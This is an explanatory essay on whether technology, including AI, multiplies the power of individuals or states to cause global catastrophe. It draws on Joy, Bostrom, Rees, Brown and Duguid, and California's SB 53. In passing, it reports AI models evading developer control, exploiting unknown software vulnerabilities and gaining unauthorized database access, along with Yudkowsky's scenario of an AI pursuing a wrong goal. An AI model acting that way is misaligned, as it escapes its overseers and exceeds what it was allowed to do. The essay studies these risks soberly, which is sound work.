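# How technology, including artificial intelligence, increases the ability to cause a global catastrophe

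## What does it mean to say that technology multiplies the power to cause a catastrophe?

A global catastrophe is an event that does very severe harm across the world, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic that kills tens of millions of people. For most of history, anyone who wanted to kill on that scale needed an army or a state. Since the early 2000s, some scientists and philosophers have argued that technology is changing this. They say that more people are gaining the means to do enormous damage, that doing it takes less money and skill than before, and that the worst they could do keeps growing. Biotechnology is the usual example. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now another, because a capable AI system can supply expertise to someone who has none.

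People who disagree about this argument are often using the same words for different things, and the trouble starts with "catastrophe".

### How much harm makes a catastrophe global

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) made the term "global catastrophic risk" prominent. It uses the term loosely, for a risk that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. Bostrom and Cirkovic exclude a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars, such as a major earthquake, and include one that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region escapes unharmed. They deliberately leave the range in between vague.

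Later writers have tended to treat the upper figure as a minimum. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, gives the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or more. The research organisation RAND (2024), which assessed these risks for the US government, found the same minimum in a paper submitted to the United Nations. RAND pointed out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so by death toll alone both are global catastrophes every year. It concluded that the definition must be meant for something new and sudden, and added other measures to the death toll, such as damage to government stability.

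*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which Bostrom wrote alone in 2019, sets a far higher threshold. At least 15 per cent of the world's population must die, or world economic output must fall by more than half for more than a decade. With about 8 billion people alive, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths, or 120 times the figure in the earlier book. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions, easily meets the earlier threshold but falls well short of this one. Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. He set the threshold high because he wanted a disaster bad enough that preventing it could justify measures as drastic as constant surveillance.

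California's law on the most capable AI models, Senate Bill 53, sets a much lower threshold. The text, held in AGORA's online archive of AI policy (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines "catastrophic risk" in terms of the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people in a single incident, or more than a billion dollars of property damage. Fifty is one 200,000th of 10 million. A bombing or a bad industrial accident could be catastrophic in this sense without noticeably affecting neighboring countries. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so this use of the term may well spread.

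An existential risk threatens human extinction or a comparable loss, such as a permanent collapse of civilization. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk, and notes that definitions of both vary. An estimate of "the chance of catastrophe" therefore means very little unless the reader knows how severe an event must be to count.

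### Four quantities

Suppose someone wants to know how much harm deliberate attacks with a certain technology will do in an average year. The answer is a product:

expected harm per year = N × a × p × H

N is the number of actors (people, groups or states) who have the means, a is the number of attempts each makes per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm a successful attempt causes.

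In an invented example, a thousand people have the means to carry out an attack, each tries once in a hundred years on average, one attempt in ten works, and each success kills 50 people. That gives ten attempts, one success and 50 deaths a year. Now a new technology doubles the number of people with the means (N), their chance of success (p) and the deaths per success (H). The expected toll rises from 50 to 400 deaths a year, even though nobody has become more hostile. Technology can be a multiplier in the sense that it raises N, p or H, and the increases multiply together.

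The product is an average, so it doesn't distinguish frequent small events from rare large ones. An average of 50 deaths a year could mean 50 deaths every year or 50 million deaths once in a million years, and only the second is a global catastrophe. The four quantities also affect each other. People who gain the means because a task has become easier will often be worse at it than those who could already do it, so a rise in N may come with a fall in the average p.

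How often people try to cause a catastrophe depends mostly on motive, which technology doesn't supply. The vast majority of people who could cause one never will. Bostrom worries about what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they would suffer badly for it. If one in a million actors belongs to this group, the nine states with nuclear weapons almost certainly include none. At the same rate, if 100 million people had comparable power, about 100 of them would belong to it.

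Technology can still affect motive indirectly. A person can more easily repeat an attempt that takes few resources. The effect on states may be much larger, because governments respond to incentives that a lone fanatic ignores. Bostrom imagines a technology that would let one nuclear power destroy another's missiles before they could be launched. Leaders with no desire for war might then attack for fear that the other side would strike first. The risk from individuals and small groups therefore depends mainly on how many have the means, while the risk from states, which are few and already powerful, depends mainly on their incentives. Groups fall between individuals and states, since they can pool money and skills that no single member has, but must recruit and keep a secret among more people.

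The product has so far described attacks, but it also applies to errors. The astronomer Martin Rees, in his foreword to the volume by Bostrom and Cirkovic, asks whether an interconnected society can protect itself against "error or terror". For errors, a is how often people do something risky, and p is the chance that it goes wrong. Here, well-meaning people run the risk in the course of ordinary work.

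A technology that gives more people powerful equipment increases the risk of a catastrophic mistake, even if every new user is kind and careful. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, in a test named Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had misjudged how part of the fuel would behave, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A decade earlier, physicists on the Manhattan Project had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had concluded that it would not. As Bostrom observes, it was lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation.

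### Lowering the barrier and raising the ceiling

A technology lowers the barrier when it lets less skilled or less well-funded people do what only experts or states could do before. It raises the ceiling when it increases the greatest harm that the most capable people or states can do. Digital imaging had similar effects on photography, since phones let almost anybody take a sharp picture and space telescopes let a few astronomers record galaxies that nobody had ever seen. In the product, a lower barrier mostly raises N and the success rate of people who would otherwise fail, while a higher ceiling mostly raises H.

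A technology can greatly increase the maximum possible harm without making that harm much easier to cause. Nuclear weapons did this. Castle Bravo was equivalent to about a thousand Hiroshima bombs, and in 1986 the superpowers held some 70,000 warheads between them. But nuclear weapons remained hard to acquire. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted only nine states that had them and no group outside a government that was believed to have ever possessed one.

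How easy an attack must be before it threatens civilization depends on how much harm one attack can do. Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment about a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If such a team could build a single small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it could make a biological agent that kills billions from one release, one team anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. The people, time and difficulty are the same in both cases. Neither scenario describes a known technology, and the second is alarming because Bostrom assumes the agent can kill billions.

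Technology could also enable a catastrophe when each person can do only limited damage. If an average person could easily build a bomb able to destroy a city, no individual could devastate civilization, since moving hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities undetected would be very hard. But Bostrom finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city.

### Dual use, tacit knowledge, uplift and bottlenecks

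Four terms come up constantly in arguments about whether a real technology works like the imaginary ones.

Something is *dual use* if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A ladder, for example, is useful to both a house painter and a burglar. Nearly everything relevant to this subject is dual use, so banning it outright is rarely attractive. Baum notes that several global catastrophic risks come from technologies with substantial benefits and so raise similar problems for regulators.

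*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing or from one another, and that written instructions don't fully convey. A bread recipe can tell a beginner to knead the dough until it is smooth and elastic, but the beginner needs practice to learn what that feels like. If a dangerous task depends heavily on tacit knowledge, publishing the instructions raises N much less than one might fear, because many of the people who read them would still lack the skill to carry them out. Historical evidence can help show how much this has protected the world.

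*Uplift* is the measured gain in someone's performance from using an AI system, compared with doing the same task without it. Suppose a hundred people try to assemble a flat-pack bookcase, and half of them can consult an AI model. If 60 per cent of the assisted half finish it and 40 per cent of the others do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The result depends heavily on what other help people have, since it is much harder to outperform people with the printed manual and a search engine than people with no help at all. California's legislators built this comparison into their law, which excludes from "catastrophic risk" any information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. The exclusion is sensible, but it suits facts better than coaching. A model can point out which step a user has got wrong, which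 no public document does, even if every fact the model mentions is in a library.

A *bottleneck* is the step or resource whose scarcity limits an attempt, even if everything else becomes easy. For nuclear weapons, the bottleneck is fissile material, which is difficult and expensive to produce. The physics has been public for generations, so an AI system could explain it to millions of people and barely change the number who could build a bomb. A small improvement at the bottleneck may therefore raise the overall chance of success much more than a large improvement at a step that was never an obstacle.

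### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

AI can contribute to a catastrophe in two ways. Someone who wants to do harm may use an AI system as a tool, much as they might use a chemistry textbook or a hired expert. Or the system may act on its own, pursuing a course of action that nobody intended and that its developers fail to stop.

The definition in Senate Bill 53 separates misuse from autonomy. One clause covers a model that provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A clause between them covers a model that, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a human committed it. Cases under this clause can be hard to classify. If somebody directs an AI agent to commit a crime and then leaves it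 alone for a week, it's not obvious whether the result is misuse or autonomy. Singer and colleagues list among the documented concerns of the past year that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Classifying any such case would require knowing what the people running the model had asked it to do.

The claim that technology multiplies the power to cause a catastrophe is about people misusing tools. Whether AI systems will develop dangerous aims of their own is a separate question with a large literature. It is relevant here only where authors connect it to misuse, as they do when discussing AI agents that people release.

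### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak form of the claim is that technology makes some harms easier to cause, which is very likely true. These harms can be serious, since an attack that kills a few hundred people is horrific even if it doesn't count as a global catastrophe.

The strong form of the claim is that technology is bringing global catastrophe within reach of individuals or small groups. Rees takes this possibility seriously in the 2008 foreword. He expects biological and cyber expertise to become "accessible to millions" and asks whether the world can cope with its village idiots when "even one could be too many". Wide access to expertise supports only the weak form. The strong form also depends on his further premise that, in a networked world, the impact of a runaway disaster could quickly become global. He says that when a steam boiler exploded, there was an upper bound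 to how horrible it could be. For the strong form to be true, something that a few people can actually do must have no such bound, or a very high one.

People often offer evidence for the weak form as if it established the strong one, which requires much more. Suppose a trial finds that beginners with an AI model complete a set of laboratory exercises more often than beginners without it. That is real uplift, but it establishes the strong form only if the exercises include the bottleneck, the skill carries over outside a supervised laboratory, someone who gains it wants to use it, and the harm would then run to millions of deaths instead of dozens. Any of these might be true, but the trial would not show whether they are. The word "catastrophic" makes the difference easy to miss, because an attack that kills 60 people already counts as catastrophic in California.

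If beginners gain nothing from a model, we still know little about how much it would help a trained scientist or a government laboratory, who may already have the tacit knowledge that the beginners lacked. A technology can increase the maximum harm that experts could cause without making it easier for beginners to cause harm.

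## Was this argument already being made in the 2000s?

Yes, and parts of the argument are older. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued in the essay *Can We Survive Technology?* that the reach of machines and weapons was growing while the Earth stayed the same size, so their effects could no longer stay local. He was thinking mainly of states. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a mostly hopeful book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He warned that such machines might copy themselves, spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. In 1999 the software engineer Bill Joy reread Drexler's book and was alarmed by it.

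### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

The engineer was Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) begins with a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told Joy that technology would keep accelerating and that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had always considered such ideas science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil and began to take them seriously.

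Joy's argument starts from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, which were terrible but which few people could make. A nuclear weapon required raw materials that almost nobody could get and information that governments guarded closely, and biological and chemical programmes tended to be large. Joy thinks genetics, nanotechnology and robotics remove these obstacles. He writes that they won't need large facilities or rare materials, and that "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." In the product N × a × p × H, this raises N, the number of actors with the means, because people can copy knowledge for almost nothing but can't copy uranium.

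The rest of the argument concerns H, the harm from one success. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered organism, or a tiny machine that can copy itself, can go on multiplying without further help from its maker. If it doubled every hour, there would be more than a million copies after twenty hours and more than a billion after thirty. The damage would no longer depend on how much material the attacker started with, which had always limited what a poor or solitary person could do. Joy calls the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and says it gives "extreme individuals" a power for evil beyond what weapons of mass destruction gave to states.

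Joy was thinking of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber. Over 17 years, Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and wounded many others, including a friend of Joy's. Kaczynski was clever, patient and willing to kill, and Joy remarks that we're lucky he wasn't a molecular biologist. If that's right, the death toll was low because of his tools, and someone just like him could do far more harm with more powerful ones.

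Joy also expected this knowledge to be harder to contain than nuclear secrets, because governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century largely in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit. As companies worked to cure diseases and improve crops, dangerous knowledge would spread through ordinary business. He also observed that nobody makes money by publicising the dangers.

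Joy's case depends on knowledge alone being enough, and this is its least secure part. He had spent his career writing software, where anyone who copies a working program has a working program. In biology, someone with complete instructions may still lack the tacit knowledge to carry them out. Joy himself says that engineers overestimate their ability to design things and that complex systems surprise the people who build them. He reasonably takes this as a reason to expect terrible accidents, but it also weakens his case, because attackers have to design things too, and their designs would also fail.

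His timetable for nanotechnology was also too short. Physicists had persuaded him around 1990 that it wouldn't work any time soon. In the summer of 1999, one of them told him that electronic components made from single molecules had become practical, and he concluded that machines able to build things molecule by molecule were quite likely within twenty years. Twenty years later, nobody had built one. A molecular factory that can copy itself is much harder to make than a molecule that works as a switch.

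### Relinquishment and the reply to it

Joy considered several ways to avoid catastrophe. Moving to other planets would leave most people behind, and the emigrants might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny defensive machines that would act as a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere, as immune systems sometimes attack the body. That left relinquishment, his term for deciding not to develop the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, not to pursue the knowledge behind them.

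Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, alone and without conditions. In Joy's account, the weapons would have taken enormous effort to create but been easy for others to copy, so American research would have armed rogue states and terrorists. Treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. The example shows that a powerful state can decide it is safer without a weapon it could have had, but it gives much less reason to expect the same of others. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

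Joy knew that verification would be harder than it had been for nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure the radioactivity from a nuclear test, and military nuclear work is reasonably separate from civilian work, but no one can separate the two inside a biotechnology company. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, new protection for the trade secrets that inspectors would see, and a code of ethics under which scientists would report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. He accepted that people would lose some privacy and freedom of action, and expected them to resist.

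Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, welcomed Joy's warning but accused him of tunnel vision, by which they meant projecting the path of a technology without asking how society would respond. Forecasters had done this before. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would heat every home and power family rockets, and that cities and nations would disappear as a result. He called the remaining difficulties "difficulties of detail", but governments, accountants, protesters and the coal industry all influenced how nuclear power developed. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century, but there were about 100.

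Genetically modified crops were a better case for Brown and Duguid, because genetics was one of Joy's three technologies. In the late 1990s the industry looked unstoppable. Within a few years Europeans had put legal and political obstacles in its way, protesters in India were attacking seed companies, and farmers were pulling up crops for fear that nobody would buy them. Brown and Duguid mention a company that earned less than a million dollars from licensing one type of modified corn and was then spending hundreds of millions to deal with its contamination of other crops.

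These brakes are real, but they work on companies. A seed company depends on customers and investors, while someone planning mass murder needs neither's approval. Public resistance can slow the spread of a technology, and so the growth of N, but it does little about a person who already has the means and wants to use them. Brown and Duguid describe a more relevant brake in the social life of laboratories. Scientists constantly compete and cooperate, so they watch one another's work, which makes it harder to release something unnoticed and easier to trace a release to its source. This doesn't help much with a loner. Brown and Duguid concede in a note that people who cut themselves off, such as Kaczynski, can be a significant threat, "though hardly to society as a whole". Joy was asking whether that last phrase would remain true.

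They also had an answer on self-replication. At the end of the eighteenth century, the economist Thomas Malthus assumed that population would double every 25 years while food production grew by the same fixed amount in each such period. By 2000, eight periods later, population would have multiplied by 2⁸, or 256, and food production by only nine. In fact population grew about sixfold and food production kept up. Things that replicate depend on their surroundings, which people can change, for example by building sewers, washing their hands and disconnecting infected computers.

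This argument works well against the machines that Drexler feared. Brown and Duguid quote the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who pointed out that artificial replicators function only in carefully controlled conditions, so early ones would be weak and easy to stop. The argument works less well against disease, because a human virus finds its surroundings in people. Brown and Duguid reply that a virus that is too efficient destroys itself by killing its hosts, but a virus can do enormous harm well short of that limit. The 1918 influenza killed only 2 to 3 per cent of the people who fell ill, according to Bostrom and Cirkovic, and still killed at least 20 to 50 million.

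The two sides were partly arguing about different sizes of disaster. Joy feared human extinction, while Brown and Duguid thought the step from existing threats to the destruction of all society was vastly larger than he supposed. They allowed that people might do "savage things to one another" with the new technologies. An attack that killed 10 million people would not refute either side, so Brown and Duguid's reply is less reassuring than they intended for anyone who counts such an attack as a global catastrophe.

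Brown and Duguid argued more convincingly that exaggerating dangers does harm. Malthus's arithmetic helped to justify harsh laws against the poor in nineteenth-century Britain, and they feared that overestimating new dangers would make civil liberties look like a luxury. They wanted new institutions to restrain the new technologies, as regulators and international bodies had done for nuclear power. They also noticed that if people act on a warning like Joy's and prevent the disaster, the person who gave the warning looks foolish.

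### Extinction, even odds and lone individuals

Over the next few years, the argument spread from a magazine to journals and books. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) lists ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly from what he thought most likely to least likely. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, and thought one malicious person with a mature version of the technology might be enough to cause extinction. He ranked an engineered biological agent lower than a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human).

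That order looks strange now, but Beard and Torres help to explain it in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*. They trace the first wave of research on existential risk to a transhumanist and "techno-utopian" worldview, whose followers hoped technology would transform human beings for the better. People who expected molecular machines to abolish disease and scarcity naturally worried about what such machines could destroy, and a virus probably seemed a less novel threat.

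Rees reached a wider public with *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. He gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. The figure became famous, but it is hard to interpret. It is a personal judgement about every danger at once, including nuclear war and environmental collapse, so it doesn't show how much risk Rees attributed to individuals with new technology. It also doesn't measure the risk of human extinction, because many people could survive the collapse of civilization.

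Rees is more useful on who might cause such a catastrophe. In his foreword to the 2008 volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, he says that individuals will soon have much more "leverage" than terrorists had then. An attack might not need an organised network, only one person with the mindset of those who write computer viruses, which he compares to an arsonist's. The comparison works for motive, because plenty of people have released computer viruses with nothing to gain. Some capable people evidently do damage for its own sake once it becomes easy. But people who write computer viruses rarely see a victim and are in no physical danger. Nobody knows how many of them would carry on if success meant millions of deaths, quite possibly including their own.

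He also disputes the assumption that anyone educated enough to be dangerous would be too sensible to do it. He argues that technically trained people can be fanatics, and mentions two groups that called themselves scientific: the Raelians, who claimed to be cloning humans, and Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves together. Neither group set out to murder outsiders, so they are weak evidence about mass murder, though better evidence that a scientific vocabulary doesn't protect people from very strange beliefs.

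Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. The encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk* lists the dangers he covered as meteor impacts, runaway global warming, bioterrorism, particle accelerator accidents and "grey goo", the popular name for Drexler's runaway machines. Posner thought they deserved attention on cost-benefit grounds. For example, suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone. With 6 billion people alive, that is an average of 6,000 deaths a year. A government could reasonably spend a lot to prevent it, even though it will almost certainly not happen in any current taxpayer's lifetime.

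A government can use Posner's approach once it has a probability, but there was no believable probability for the risks that new technology puts in the hands of individuals. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by counting craters and tracking asteroids. There is no similar record for grey goo, and the chance of bioterrorism depends on what people will decide to do.

### Biology becomes the main case

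While these writers thought about extinction, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, studied a more immediate risk, the misuse of biological research. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) identified seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they went ahead, and relied heavily on scientists to govern themselves. A broader second report, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), warned that a fixed list of dangerous organisms would not keep up with the science, and that the relevant skills were spreading around the world. Both reports favoured continuing the research with more care over relinquishing it, partly because defences against disease depend on it.

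Nouri and Chyba, who wrote the biotechnology chapter of the 2008 volume, took these studies as a sign that the problem was "real, not hype". They begin with Moore's law, which holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every 18 months. At that rate, the number grows about a millionfold in thirty years, which is how individuals came to own more computing power than the most advanced nations had a few decades earlier. Biotechnology was improving as fast or faster by at least one measure, the time needed to make a given sequence of DNA. Nouri and Chyba expected it to spread as computing had, from big institutions to small groups of competent people and even to individuals.

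They had better evidence than Joy because they could point to things scientists had already done. Researchers had built a virus from scratch, and the time needed to make a genome of that size had since fallen from years to weeks. Others had reconstructed an extinct virus that had once caused a pandemic. Genetic changes had made some animal viruses much deadlier to their hosts, and Bostrom and Cirkovic note that in one case the researchers had not intended this.

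However, trained scientists did all of this work. The comparison with computers also overlooks that computers became personal because manufacturers did the difficult part and sold a finished product that anyone could switch on. Faster DNA synthesis speeds up only one step, which may not be the bottleneck for a beginner.

Nouri and Chyba weighed the threat of bioterrorism against the toll of infectious diseases, which were killing about 14 million people a year. The 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States had killed five. A policy that made bioterrorism a little harder and medical research a little slower could therefore cause many more deaths than it prevented, unless it stopped an attack far larger than any on record. Participants in a 2005 meeting in Kampala agreed that biological weapons would be catastrophic for Africa, but called it "illegitimate" to address them without also addressing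 public health.

Nouri and Chyba asked whether there had been so few attacks mainly because terrorists lacked the ability or because they lacked the wish, since the answer affects what will happen when the ability spreads. They recall George Kennan, the American diplomat whose 1947 article shaped US policy towards the Soviet Union for decades. Kennan wrote almost entirely about what Soviet leaders wanted and hardly at all about their weapons, whereas most studies of biological terrorism focused on weapons and paid little attention to what terrorists wanted. Among the sceptics, Nouri and Chyba single out Milton Leitenberg, who argued in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that American officials had greatly exaggerated the danger. Neither side could settle the disagreement by listing what laboratories had achieved.

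Nouri and Chyba disagreed with Joy about remedies. Joy had looked to Cold War treaties for a model, but they said those treaties offered no good models for biotechnology. Diplomats negotiate slowly and biotechnology changes quickly. Large-scale inspection also makes less sense when the work is small in scale and happens in many places. They wanted a strategy that covered natural disease, state weapons programmes, individuals and laboratory accidents together, so that action against one didn't weaken the defence against another.

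The fullest version of the argument in the 2008 volume is about molecular manufacturing, a technology that didn't exist. A desktop factory would be able to build almost anything from a downloaded design, including another factory. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, whose chapter Bostrom and Cirkovic summarise, thought the nanotechnology that laboratories were already using posed no new global catastrophic risk. But they expected that with molecular manufacturing, many individuals, companies and states could acquire enough power "to destroy all unprotected humans". With so many actors, the chance that at least one powerful actor would be insane was "not small". An automated system might also release a weapon by accident, or two rivals might escalate until one felt compelled to strike. Phoenix and Treder concluded that unless somebody found an adequate defence, the world would have to keep the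 number of actors seeking such weapons to a minimum.

This argument includes madness, accident and rivalry, as well as growth in both the number of actors and the harm each can do. If molecular manufacturing worked as described, the conclusion would be difficult to fault. The reasoning applies to biology only to the extent that biology gives many people comparable power, and the evidence for that was much weaker. Bostrom and Cirkovic nevertheless placed biotechnology among the risks that were already substantial or would probably become so within about a decade. They put molecular manufacturing and AI further off.

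Similar work was going on in Russia. Turchin (2008), in *Structure of the global catastrophe*, examined the risks of human extinction in the twenty-first century, and Bostrom (2008) contributed a short piece to the book, *Parenthetical word*. In *A map typology of human extinction risks*, Alexey Turchin describes his liking for exhaustive lists and says that his list of dangers soon reached about a hundred, though he didn't think all of them were serious. A long list raises a slightly different worry from Joy's, because it concerns the number of ways to destroy the world rather than the number of people who could do it. Shovelain and Turchin (2018) later combined the two worries in a draft model in which cheaper technologies reach a growing number of agents.

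### What people expected of AI

Joy, Rees and the 2008 volume all mention AI, but not in the role that now worries people most. Joy was thinking mainly of raw computing power. He expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his time by 2030, and thought this power, combined with advances in genetics and the physical sciences, would let people redesign the world. He also expected intelligent robots by about the same date, and saw robots that could copy themselves as another technology that could multiply out of control. Rees mentions in his foreword that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans ever need to make, but in a passage on the distant future, separate from his fear that biological expertise will become widely available.

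One contributor to the 2008 volume, Eliezer Yudkowsky, saw AI as the main danger. In a draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) says that he could find no major existing works on the subject to cite. He describes a powerful AI as a system that steers the future towards some target, and thinks that disaster would come from giving it the wrong target. Its builders might misunderstand their own code, or they might succeed in building something that nobody should have wanted. Few people would knowingly press a button that would destroy the world, but he feared that somebody would press it believing it did something else.

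This story is about error and requires no malicious person. It also concerns AI's own behavior, so it is only loosely connected to the claim that technology empowers attackers. Still, Yudkowsky makes two points that also apply to attackers. The first is about motive. He describes people who reason that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and conclude that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, without asking whether it would want to bake them. Someone who concludes from "thousands of people could build this weapon" that "one of them will" has made the same mistake, or at least has left out a step that needs its own evidence.

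Yudkowsky also argued that relinquishment is so hard because it requires everyone to cooperate. A well-behaved majority is enough to keep a society safe when the few who misbehave can do only limited damage, but not when a single defector can cause a global catastrophe. Since he thought it impossible to get everyone to agree to halt a dangerous technology altogether, he preferred to ask which technologies people could speed up or slow down. He saw AI as the greatest danger but possibly also the best protection against the others, and he hoped that a well-designed AI would come before nanotechnology and help to deal with it.

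Yudkowsky is also usually credited with the best-known joke on this subject, sometimes called Moore's law for mad science, that "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" falls by one point every 18 months. The joke's first appearance is uncertain, though people quote it as if it summed up the thinking of the 2000s. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* dates it to nearly twenty years after a remark Yudkowsky made in 1996, or around 2015. Unless an earlier use is found, the joke is poor evidence of what people thought in 2008.

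If the joke were true, a slow, steady fall in the minimum IQ would rapidly increase the number of people able to destroy the world. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose that destroying the world took an IQ of 160 at some date. About one person in 30,000 scores that high, which is some 250,000 people in a population of 8 billion. Fifteen years later the minimum would have dropped to 150, and about 3.4 million people would meet it. After another fifteen years it would be 140, and around 30 million people would meet it. The number grows about tenfold each time because scores closer to the average are more common.

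Nobody has measured any such threshold, of course, and the joke treats intelligence as the bottleneck, which it often isn't.

The worry today is that an AI system could give someone without training the sort of advice that once required an expert. Joy, Rees and Yudkowsky don't describe this. Brown and Duguid came closest, though they were trying to be reassuring. They wrote that software agents were good at gathering, sorting and selecting information but often inept at tasks that called for judgement or "tacit understanding", and so were better seen as complements to people than as rivals. They didn't discuss how software that complements people could also help someone who wants to kill. They also thought that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old. AI systems now hold conversations and write software, so the limits that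 made software agents seem harmless have largely gone.

Rees foresaw that biological expertise would reach millions of people, but he didn't suggest that a machine would deliver it. Joy and Yudkowsky probably missed AI's role as an adviser for different reasons. Joy assumed that knowledge would soon be available to anyone who wanted it, so attackers wouldn't need a teacher. Yudkowsky was thinking about minds that would quickly become too powerful to be anyone's assistant, and he thought sudden jumps in intelligence were the most likely course. Neither gave much thought to a period of years in which AI could teach a difficult subject and still do what its users asked.

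## How do later analyses of catastrophic risk differ from those of the 2000s?

Writers in the 2000s gave many reasons to worry but seldom said exactly what they were predicting. Joy, for example, thought that extreme individuals were about to gain terrible powers, but he could still turn out to be right even if nothing happened for fifty years. Later authors have tried to make the claim precise enough to debate. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the most careful attempt, and much of the later debate is about whether its central metaphor is apt.

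### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Most of the balls so far have been white, and people are far richer and live far longer than they did two centuries ago. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent and cannot uninvent a technology. He acknowledges that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the peoples of the Americas and Australia, although those peoples had not invented them.

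If inventing is like drawing balls from an urn that may contain black ones, each standing for a catastrophic technology, a long safe record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose that one major invention in a thousand were catastrophic, independently of the others. The chance of making a thousand inventions without a catastrophic one would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so a safe record of that length would not be surprising. The chance for five thousand inventions would be less than 1 per cent.

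To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

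In this history, which he calls "easy nukes", Szilard realizes he must keep his discovery secret. But if he asks other physicists to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, and explaining why would spread the secret. If Szilard and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, universities close their physics departments, and the students they expel wonder what the danger could be. Some of them work it out, and some of those tell their friends to impress them. Foreign scientists make the discovery independently.

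The government could try to eliminate the materials instead, but civilization can hardly do without metal, and pieces of broken glass would remain indefinitely. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, people leave the cities and the authorities execute anyone who keeps forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too damaged to make more.

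Bostrom's thought experiment, in which nuclear weapons are easy to make, is persuasive about what would follow from such a discovery. It isn't evidence that such a discovery is possible, because he had to invent the physics. But it does show how much the world has depended on the luck that weapons-grade uranium is hard to produce. Treaties have helped keep nuclear weapons rare, but they had a scarce material to control.

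### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom claims that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or an economic collapse of similar gravity.

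The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they can't reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so it can't reliably solve problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake. Third, people's motivations are diverse. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to destroy civilization whatever the consequences for themselves.

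The hypothesis could therefore be true without civilization being doomed, because people might change one of these features in time to prevent the devastation. A vulnerability can also close again, for instance if somebody invents an affordable defence. But the hypothesis gives no date for "at some point" and no measure for "sufficiently", so it's hard to imagine an observation that would refute it. It is best understood as a claim about what kind of world this is, not as a forecast for any particular decade.

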